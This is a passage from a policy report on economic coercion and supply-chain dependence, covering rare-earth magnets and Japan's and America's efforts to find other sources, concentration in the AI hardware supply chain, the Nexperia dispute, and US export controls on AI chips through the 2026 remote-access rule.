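They compare what countries do in this situation with what a planner would choose for the whole world:

| Who decides | Dominant state's network | Home alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A planner for the whole world | Subsidise | Subsidise |
| Each country, expecting no coercion | Leave alone | Same subsidy |
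| Each country, expecting coercion | Ban | Same subsidy |

The ban causes the damage. The subsidy to the home alternative is the same in every row because it corrects a separate problem, which is that firms ignore the benefit to other domestic users when they adopt the home system.

Magnets are less prone to this spiral than payments, because one buyer leaving does little harm to the others. The greater danger is that governments will duplicate each other's efforts. If ten of them each insist on a national magnet factory, all ten factories may be too small to produce cheaply.

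### How much reliance has to go

A country can remove much of a threat without becoming self-sufficient. With an elasticity of substitution of 3, the withdrawal formula implies that losing a supplier with a 95 percent share raises the cost of an equally useful bundle of imports by 347 percent. If the share is 80 percent, the increase is 124 percent. To get from 95 to 80 percent, the buyer has to shift less than a sixth of what it buys from that supplier, and this removes almost two-thirds of the extra cost it would face if the supplier withdrew.

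The next 15 points, from 80 to 65 percent, lower the cost increase by much less, from 124 to 69 percent. If substitutes are better, with an elasticity of 6, the move from 95 to 80 percent still cuts the cost increase by more than half.

These figures again assume that the other suppliers can expand. An average can also hide complete dependence for a single material. A country that buys 80 percent of its rare earths from China may buy all of its dysprosium there, and the formula gives an infinite cost for a share of 100 percent.

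### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Example or cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Buys time | About $200 million a year, net, to hold a year's worth of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China | Runs out, and is hard to fill once controls begin |
| Second source | Lowers the dominant supplier's share | Mineral refineries outside the dominant country cost 20 to over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run | Takes years to build |
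| Redesign | Reduces or removes the need for the part | Japan's 30 percent cut in rare-earth demand | Needs research and testing |
| Subsidy or guaranteed price | Keeps a costlier producer in business | The American price floor for MP Materials | The bill grows if prices fall |
| Buyers' alliance | Spreads the cost | Japan and France are jointly funding a refinery | Partners may compete for the output in a crisis |

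The cost figures for stockpiles and refineries come from the IEA. Stockpiling looks cheap, but stored rare-earth oxide is of little use to a country without plants to turn it into metal and magnets. Stockpiles work best when another source of supply will be ready before they run out.

The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China for magnet rare earths from non-Chinese sources would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, or $6 billion a year. It also estimates that full Chinese controls would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk. If a cut-off cost only 1 percent of that, or $65 billion, the investment would pay for itself by preventing one cut-off about every 11 years, even if the new plants earned nothing.

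Someone still has to pay the higher price in ordinary years. Rare earths make up about 40 percent of the cost of a magnet, so if their price tripled, a magnet would cost about 80 percent more, but a car would cost only 0.1 percent more. Carmakers could easily absorb this, but a magnet maker that paid the higher price alone would lose its customers to Chinese competitors. The IEA therefore recommends different help for different markets. Copper producers mostly need help with construction costs, while producers in small markets such as rare earths may need guaranteed prices or sales, because one dominant supplier can move the price.

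Alliances can make a project affordable for each partner. Japan's trade ministry, METI, agreed to put about €100 million into a French project to produce heavy rare earths, and France is providing about €106 million.

### Japan since 2010

In October 2010, a month after the trawler collision, Japan prepared a supplementary budget of 100 billion yen, then worth $1.2 billion, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023). The official who put the package together recalled in The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* that he was accused of asking for far more than he needed.

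The main beneficiary outside Japan was Lynas, an Australian mining company. A Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz financed it from 2011. When rare-earth prices fell, Lynas nearly went bankrupt, and in 2016 its Japanese lenders eased the terms of its loan to keep it in business, as Quartz reported. They changed the terms again in 2019 to secure priority for Japan until 2038. In 2023 they invested another A$200 million to obtain heavy rare earths, according to SMM's *Japan's First Investment in Heavy Rare Earth Mines* (2023).

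Japan's reliance on Chinese rare earths has fallen from about 90 to 58 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). With an elasticity of substitution of 3, that fall would reduce the extra cost of a cut-off from 216 to 54 percent.

Most of this progress was in light rare earths. Japan still depends on China for all of its heavy rare earths, according to trade ministry data reported by TrendForce. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) put the figure at more than 80 percent. By either figure, Japan was badly exposed when China tightened its controls in January 2026. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material in the first half of the year, 82 percent less than in the same months of 2024, and none came from China in four of the six months. A customer told Reuters that the magnet maker Shin-Etsu had stopped taking new orders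 for magnets containing dysprosium, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc 'siết van' với Nhật Bản* (2026).

Redesigning products has protected some companies better than new mines have. According to TrendForce, the magnet maker Proterial has cut its use of heavy rare earths to a tenth of what it was around 2000, and Daido Steel has developed magnets that contain none.

In March 2026 Lynas agreed to reserve 75 percent of its heavy rare-earth output for Japan. The deal makes Japan's supply more secure but leaves every other country to compete for the remaining quarter. This is a mild case of the problem in Clayton and colleagues' model, since Japan has no reason to consider the harm to other buyers.

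### The American effort since 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake of about 15 percent in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, for $400 million. It guaranteed the company a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material. It also promised to buy magnets from the company's next factory, which is due to start up in late 2028, according to *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026).

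The agreement also required MP Materials to stop selling to Chinese customers, and its quarterly loss widened to $41.8 million, according to Reuters' *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). A year later the loss had halved. MP Materials (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 it produced 1,018 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium, 41 percent more than a year earlier, and recorded $8.1 million of income from the price guarantee. General Motors has approved its magnets, but deliveries will grow slowly because GM has to introduce them one vehicle programme at a time.

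Federal support goes well beyond one company. In early 2026 the US Export-Import Bank approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals. A federal total would mean little because it would combine loans, shares, promised purchases and a guarantee whose cost depends on the market. Across advanced economies, public finance commitments for critical minerals reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 level, according to the IEA. Governments have paid out considerably less than they have committed.

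Most of the new projects are mines, although magnet production is the bigger gap. The IEA expects existing magnet plants outside China, including their planned expansions, to meet well below 20 percent of demand outside China in 2035. Even with entirely new projects, magnet capacity would be only about a third of mining capacity.

The outlook for refining is better. If planned projects open on time, the leading country's share of rare-earth refining will fall to 70 percent by 2035, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. The United States could meet about 95 percent of its demand for magnet rare earths by 2030, according to a Reuters analysis republished in Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025). That forecast covers the materials, not the finished magnets, and assumes that everything is built on schedule,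 which rarely happens in mining.

### How the supplier can respond

China can respond to the loss of customers by letting prices fall until new producers go out of business, as Lynas nearly did. The American guarantee makes this tactic less useful because the government's payments keep MP Materials in business. At the company's present rate of sales, the guarantee costs about $32 million a year with the market price at about $100 a kilogram, and would cost about $200 million if the price fell to $60. The Pentagon could afford that, while Chinese producers would lose revenue on everything they sold at the lower price. Producers without a guarantee would still be at risk of failing.

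Withholding equipment and know-how may be more effective. One important process spreads heavy rare earths along the boundaries between a magnet's crystal grains, so the magnet needs less of them. According to the IEA, only one company outside China makes the equipment for this process, and its version reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese one. China's suspended October 2025 rules would require a licence even for training or consulting that passes on processing technology, as Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) points out.

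China can also blacklist its new rivals, as it did in June 2026 when it banned dual-use exports to MP Materials. The company still set a production record the next quarter.

Restricting exports and undercutting foreign refineries can work against each other. China's export controls have pushed European prices for dysprosium and terbium to about five times the Chinese level. This gives Chinese magnet makers a large cost advantage, but it also makes new refineries outside China more profitable. To drive those refineries out of business, China would have to export more and give up some of its immediate leverage.

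### Does countersubsidy repeat what it condemns?

American officials have long complained about Chinese subsidies, and the US government now owns part of the mining company MP Materials and subsidizes it by guaranteeing a minimum price. In Clayton and colleagues' model, bans on the foreign product cause fragmentation, while a subsidy to a domestic alternative does no harm by itself, provided that the industry becomes more productive as it grows. By that standard, the Pentagon's price floor is easier to defend than the condition that MP Materials stop selling to China.

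The effect of state support also depends on how much of the market a government is trying to win. Support that creates a second source with 20 percent of the market makes most buyers safer, including those in other countries, while raising one country's share from 50 to 94 percent makes them more vulnerable, whatever the purpose. China's subsidies for replacements for American chips are likewise protective unless they aim at a dominant share of the world market.

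Countersubsidy can still waste money, as China's shipyards did. The American guarantee sensibly fixes a price rather than a profit, so MP Materials gains whenever it lowers its costs. Ending the support may be difficult. The guarantee began on 1 October 2025 and is due to expire in 2035, when magnet plants outside China may still fall far short of demand. The Pentagon is also a large shareholder, so it would lose money if it let the guarantee lapse and the company failed.

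## Who depends on whom in AI hardware

No single country controls the supply chain for AI accelerators, whereas China controls most of the one for rare-earth magnets. American companies design most of the accelerators, and Chinese refineries supply several of the metals needed to make them. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have some of the suppliers that are hardest to replace at the steps in between.

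### From the refinery to the data centre

Engineers lay out an accelerator's billions of transistors with specialised design software. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence and a US-based unit of Germany's Siemens sell 74 percent of this software, according to Akimitsu.

TSMC then makes the processor in Taiwan, using ASML's lithography machines to print the circuits. ASML has suppliers it can't easily replace either. Its most advanced machines need mirrors from the German company Zeiss and light sources developed in California.

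The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out very quickly. TSMC mounts the stacks beside the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Only three companies make HBM in large volumes. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of the market, and Micron of the United States had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by the Russian news site CNews. Nvidia sells most of the finished accelerators.

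Thousands of accelerators inside a data centre exchange much of their data as light through glass fibre. Optical modules convert the electrical signals into light and back. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest makers of these modules, and much of their output goes into American AI data centres. Most of the signal-processing chips inside the modules come from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. Beijing could therefore delay American data centres by banning exports of the modules, but Washington could cut off the chips that Chinese module makers need. American companies such as Coherent also make optical modules, so a Chinese ban would probably cause a shortage and delays, not a complete halt.

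Power equipment comes from a wider range of suppliers. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most large gas turbines. China is strongest in batteries, since it processes 93 percent of the world's graphite, which most battery cells contain. Akimitsu gives electricity no concentration score because the main obstacle in the United States is the wait for a grid connection, which is about five years for a typical new power plant.

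China also produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium. In a data centre, gallium is mostly in the lasers of optical modules and in some power-supply chips, since the accelerator's processor is made of silicon. Gallium occurs in the ore that aluminium refineries process. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment without opening a mine, so Chinese gallium is easier to replace in the long run than China's share suggests.

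### Where the concentration is

Akimitsu scores the stages with the concentration index (HHI), on which a market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and finds that concentration rises towards the raw inputs. But the scores for most of the later stages are based on companies' shares, while those for minerals are based on countries' shares. The last column below makes the stages comparable by adding up the shares of each country's companies, with Siemens's design-software unit counted as American.

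| Stage | Leading share | Index by firm | Index by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | – | 9,804 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 5,476 |
| Most advanced fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | – | 8,464 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | About 6,600 |
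| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | 7,396 | 7,396 |
| Cloud computing | Three American firms, 63% | 1,410 | 3,969 |
| Use of AI models | Largest firm, 19% | 1,149 | 5,445 |

Several of these figures are minimums because they leave out small suppliers. The memory row uses 2025 shares. The figures for model use come from one website that passes queries to many developers' models, so they may not represent the whole market.

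When concentration is measured by country, every stage is far above the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market, and concentration rises much less towards the raw inputs. The rise is uneven even in Akimitsu's own figures, where lithography, in the middle of the chain, scores highest and copper mining, at 1,206, scores lower than cloud computing.

Akimitsu acknowledges that a high market share does not always bring market power. AI model use, for example, scores 5,445 by country, but a customer can switch to a model from another country within minutes.

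The United States depends on Taiwan to make nearly all its best chips and on South Korea for most of the memory used with them. Both are friendly suppliers with strong reasons to keep selling, but a war or a major earthquake could stop production in Taiwan regardless of what its government wanted. China depends on the same places, and American pressure has already cut it off from their most advanced products.

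### Nvidia's software

Before the American export controls, Nvidia chips provided about 90 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. This was only partly because they were faster than rival chips.

Most AI developers write their programs with a free toolkit such as PyTorch and seldom program the chip directly. The toolkit passes each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, to a small program called a kernel, written for that type of chip. Nvidia and its customers have been writing and tuning kernels for its CUDA platform since 2007. A rival chipmaker has to supply its own version of every kernel a model needs. The model may not run if a kernel is missing, and a single slow kernel can delay the others. The rival also needs software that lets thousands of chips share their results, and its customers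 need engineers who can diagnose failed training runs.

A chip's rated speed doesn't show how much of that speed software can achieve in practice. Suppose Nvidia's chip and a rival's are both rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second. During training, well-tuned software achieves 40 percent of that speed on Nvidia's chip, while the rival's software achieves only 25 percent on its own. A job that takes 100 days on Nvidia's chips then takes 160 days on the same number of the rival's. The buyer could make up the difference with 60 percent more chips, but would also need more electricity, memory and optical links.

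Moving existing programs to another chip is mostly a one-off expense, so it matters less to large buyers. If the move costs $20 million, a company that spends $40 million on chips would need a 50 percent discount to cover it. A company that spends $4 billion would need only 0.5 percent. Lock-in is therefore weakest among the customers whose orders matter most to Nvidia. Google, for example, trains its models on chips of its own design.

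Moving a finished model to different chips is also easier than moving training, because running the model repeats a smaller set of operations. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

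HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit, says software used to be the main barrier to using Ascend chips but has become less of one over the past 18 months. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, the unit says changes in AI model design have made developers less reliant on CUDA's special features. HiSilicon has an interest in saying this, but DeepSeek has released software tools to help other developers use Ascend, which suggests that it considers the chips usable. The American controls have probably sped up the change, because developers who cannot count on getting Nvidia chips have a good reason to switch.

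### Nexperia and the two-cent chip

An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, but the server around it also needs very cheap chips that switch currents and protect circuits. Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker, makes such chips, and Beijing blocked its exports from China in 2025. The company ships more than 110 billion components a year, according to Nexperia's *Company message* (2026). Its annual sales are roughly $2 billion, so the average component sells for about two cents. *Chip shortage puts German carmakers in a tight spot* (Wetzel, 2025) puts Nexperia's share of the global market at 40 percent, presumably referring to basic car chips.

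Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, in Germany and Britain. It sent many of them to Dongguan in southern China for cutting and packaging. About 70 percent of its shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The European factories and the Chinese plant needed each other to supply customers.

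#### The intervention and the shortage

The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The act had not been used since 1952. Zhang Xuezheng, who controlled Wingtech, was also Nexperia's chief executive. The Dutch government accused him of improperly transferring money and technology to a foreign entity, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025).

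American export controls were part of the background. Wingtech was on the US Entity List, so the new American rule on subsidiaries also covered Nexperia, and the Dutch government was trying to get Nexperia an exemption. In October, after some of Nexperia's board members went to court, Amsterdam judges suspended Zhang and put nearly all the company's shares under independent control.

China stopped exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. The German parts maker Bosch put about 3,500 of the 7,100 workers at three European plants on leave or on changed hours, according to figures in DIGITIMES. Nissan planned to make 1,400 fewer vehicles in one week at its plant in Kyushu, Japan.

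After the American and Chinese presidents met near Busan, China agreed to let chip supplies resume. In November the Dutch government suspended its order and called China's steps a show of goodwill. China thus obtained a concession less than two months after the block began, although the wider deal with Washington makes it hard to tell how much the block contributed. Pressure on the Dutch government did not get Wingtech its company back, because an independent court's measures remained in force and the government said it could not interfere with the judges.

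The shortage continued after the export block ended. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that Nexperia's European side had stopped sending wafers to China, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. In December, Honda announced that two of its Japanese plants would close for two days in January 2026 and then run at reduced capacity, according to SemiMedia's *Chip shortage forces Honda to halt and cut output* (2025).

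#### Two halves of a company

Each half of Nexperia has since been replacing what the other supplied. The Chinese unit found other sources of wafers and said in March 2026 that it had begun producing its own chips. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In May it said it was already supplying many products as usual and expected the rest to return to normal gradually during the year.

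Nexperia's owners and managers are still fighting in court. Wingtech has sued in China for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and to regain control of the company. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors, or face fines of up to €300 million. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials running Nexperia proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest. The officials deny preparing to divide the company but acknowledge that its Chinese units have in effect already separated. Wingtech plans to appeal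 and says the ruling has no legal force in China.

The dispute has been ruinous for Wingtech, whose revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Most of that damage must come from losing control of Nexperia, not from the short export block. The block let Beijing put pressure on European carmakers within weeks while giving up little. A second block would probably hurt the carmakers less, because Nexperia now has more packaging capacity outside China.

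### China's subsidised substitutes

China has been trying to make its own chips for much longer than the United States has restricted AI accelerators. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. That comes to 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. The fund mostly buys shares in chip companies, so this total overstates the subsidy.

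Officials have also helped by finding customers. In 2025 the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing then began pressing companies to buy domestic accelerators, ServerNews reports. Washington later allowed sales of the better H200, but by mid-2026 shipments to the region brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Huawei executive Eric Xu says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. He accepts that Chinese chips are less powerful but says customers can be sure of getting them.

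#### Ascend's performance and output

The Ascend 950PR performs between Nvidia's H100 and H200, chips from 2022 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C processors with optical links, but it uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Huawei said that more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C were in use by September 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each had 384 processors, they would contain more than 384,000 chips in total.

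Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the figure at 4 percent even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips, and projects a drop to 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei can lead the Chinese market with so little output only because Nvidia sells almost nothing there.

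The main shortage is memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and estimated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. But the processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in December 2024 the United States barred foreign makers from selling it to China. Epoch AI's estimate includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. An accelerator that Huawei designs and SMIC makes may therefore still depend on South Korea for its memory.

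#### Domestic memory

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). It is now the world's fourth-largest maker of such memory, with 9.5 percent of revenue. Memory prices have soared, so the profit is weak evidence that state support made CXMT efficient. But the profit lets the company pay for much of its own expansion, which also drew on 57.9 billion yuan from a share sale in July.

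HBM is much harder to make. CXMT has sent samples to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026, but only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM chips work, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation of SK Hynix's. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

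The shortage has raised prices for Chinese buyers. Huawei recently increased the price of the Ascend 950DT, the chip DeepSeek plans to use, by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce.

So far these substitutes protect China from foreign pressure more than they give it power over others. A Chinese developer without Nvidia chips pays more and trains its models more slowly, but it can still run them on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei cannot meet demand at home and supplies only a few customers abroad, though it is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. This balance could shift if China one day makes far more accelerators than it needs, as it came to do with ships and solar panels.

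## How dependence shapes controls on AI chips

The United States restricts China's access to AI chips while its own companies rely on Chinese metals, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. The last premise of the claim is that a state in that position has to take its own dependences into account when it designs controls. American policy since 2022 is a good test of this, because officials have repeatedly had to decide what to restrict, whose help to seek and what to give up when China retaliated.

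| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines bound for China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the technical limits and required licences for many more countries |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced |
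| April to July 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20, then agreed to allow it again |
| January 2026 | Opened the way for licensed sales of the faster H200 |
| November 2026 | Extended the controls to rented computing power and repealed the Diffusion Rule |

The 2022 limits were based partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed its chips' connections and kept selling. In 2023 BIS replaced that measure with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is roughly a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. BIS has rewritten its rules so often partly because companies that want to keep a market keep looking for legal ways to serve it.

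### Which stage to control

Restrictions on finished accelerators are hard to enforce because the chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese companies had ordered H200s legally at about $27,000 each, or $216,000 for eight. Even after paying for the rest of the server, a smuggler could make a large profit. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reports. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips.

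A ban on finished chips also leaves China's chipmakers without foreign competition at home. They would probably meet domestic demand themselves if they could buy all the foreign machines and memory they wanted, so BIS restricts those too. Its December 2024 package was meant to limit China's ability to "indigenize" advanced chip production, according to the press release quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

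Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to enforce than controls on chips. An advanced lithography machine is about the size of a bus, its maker knows every customer, and its owner needs the maker's parts and technicians for years. But controls on machines work slowly, because factories that already have them can keep producing chips.

Memory is a good target for a different reason. An accelerator needs both a processor and several stacks of HBM, so whichever is scarcer sets the output:

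accelerators = the smaller of (processors) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

Suppose each AI accelerator needs one processor and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China can make 3 million processors a year but obtain only 6.4 million stacks. It can then build 800,000 accelerators a year. Blocking a million of the processors would not reduce that output, while blocking 1.6 million of the stacks would cut it to 600,000. But the best stage to control can change. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT learns to make HBM reliably, another component will limit output instead.

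Each control also gives Chinese makers of the restricted input more customers. China now requires companies building chip factories to show that at least half of their equipment is Chinese, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). A control on machines may delay Chinese accelerators longer than a control on chips, but it also speeds up work on Chinese machines.

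American dependence on foreign memory probably limited how far BIS could restrict Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. In August 2025 BIS withdrew a permission that let a few foreign companies bring American equipment into their Chinese plants without a licence, and presented this as fairness to American competitors. It said it would license the companies to keep running the plants but not to expand or upgrade them (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Closing the plants would have cut the world's supply of ordinary memory and hurt the two companies that make most of the HBM in American accelerators.

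### Whose consent is needed

BIS can control foreign-made goods with its own foreign direct product rule, or it can persuade another government to adopt a matching control.

The rule works well on companies with a lot to lose in the United States. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence. Bosch had reported itself to BIS.

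ASML's machines are a harder case because the Dutch government has its own views on what the company may sell. The Siberian pipeline dispute had shown the risk of giving orders to European companies against their governments' wishes. This time Washington negotiated, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls. When BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

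South Korea got no such exemption. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the December 2024 rule added HBM to the control list and extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made items. The rule therefore covers Korean memory. SK Hynix probably lost little by obeying, because customers elsewhere wanted nearly all the HBM it could make. That made Korean consent less important than Dutch consent, though the United States depends heavily on both countries.

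An agreement with an ally takes longer and may cover less than Washington wants, but the ally's own officials enforce it, and foreign manufacturers have less reason to remove American parts from their products. Under a unilateral rule, a manufacturer that stops using American technology can sell to its Chinese customers again. BIS has made it very difficult to avoid the rule this way by covering some machines that contain a single American chip, but manufacturers gain more from avoiding the rule when it blocks more of their sales.

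Broad rules can also hurt friendly countries by accident. Since November 2026, factories have needed a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the chip's designer as "approved" or "authorized". Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

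### Renting computing power

By January 2025 Chinese companies were renting many of the chips they could not buy. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of the American cloud company Oracle, and that Chinese companies were behind much of the data-centre construction in Malaysia. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to receive advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips, and Business Standard reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

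#### The threshold

BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips involved.

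Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, leaving out a shortcut that skips zeros. So:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounded limit of 750 chips. The limit is the same for the H200, which has more and faster memory but the same total processing performance (TPP). For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips.

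A limit equivalent to 758 H100s is low for training a large model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. Running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold at which the Diffusion Rule began to control models. That rule also let companies export more than twice this limit without a licence if the shipment qualified as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale.

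Splitting an order between sites does not always keep it under the limit. A Chinese company that rents 600 H100s at each of two data centres uses 9.5 million TPP at each, which is under the limit. But if the two sites share work as one system, BIS counts them together, and the total of 19 million is over the limit.

#### Who has to obey

The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence, as if it had transferred the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. BIS makes no exception for American-owned data centres, but it does exempt computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. BIS will decide applications case by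 case.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up with prohibited users. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports monthly on what it ships. This exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones.

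BIS has no police powers in Malaysia, so the rule relies mostly on foreign operators wanting to buy more American chips. Operators that serve Chinese companies without a licence face "future export restrictions". BIS also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). American dependence on Malaysia makes the import threat less credible, since Malaysia packages and tests many of the chips that American companies buy.

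The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not passed, and WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

#### The likely effect

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the first weeks after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the retreat had begun earlier. Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

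The Institute for Progress had expected China to add computing power equivalent to 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it rented abroad. Its researcher Tim Fist thinks the rule could roughly halve this remote access, according to the German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). On those figures, China would lose the equivalent of about 325,000 H100s, a quarter of the year's expected growth.

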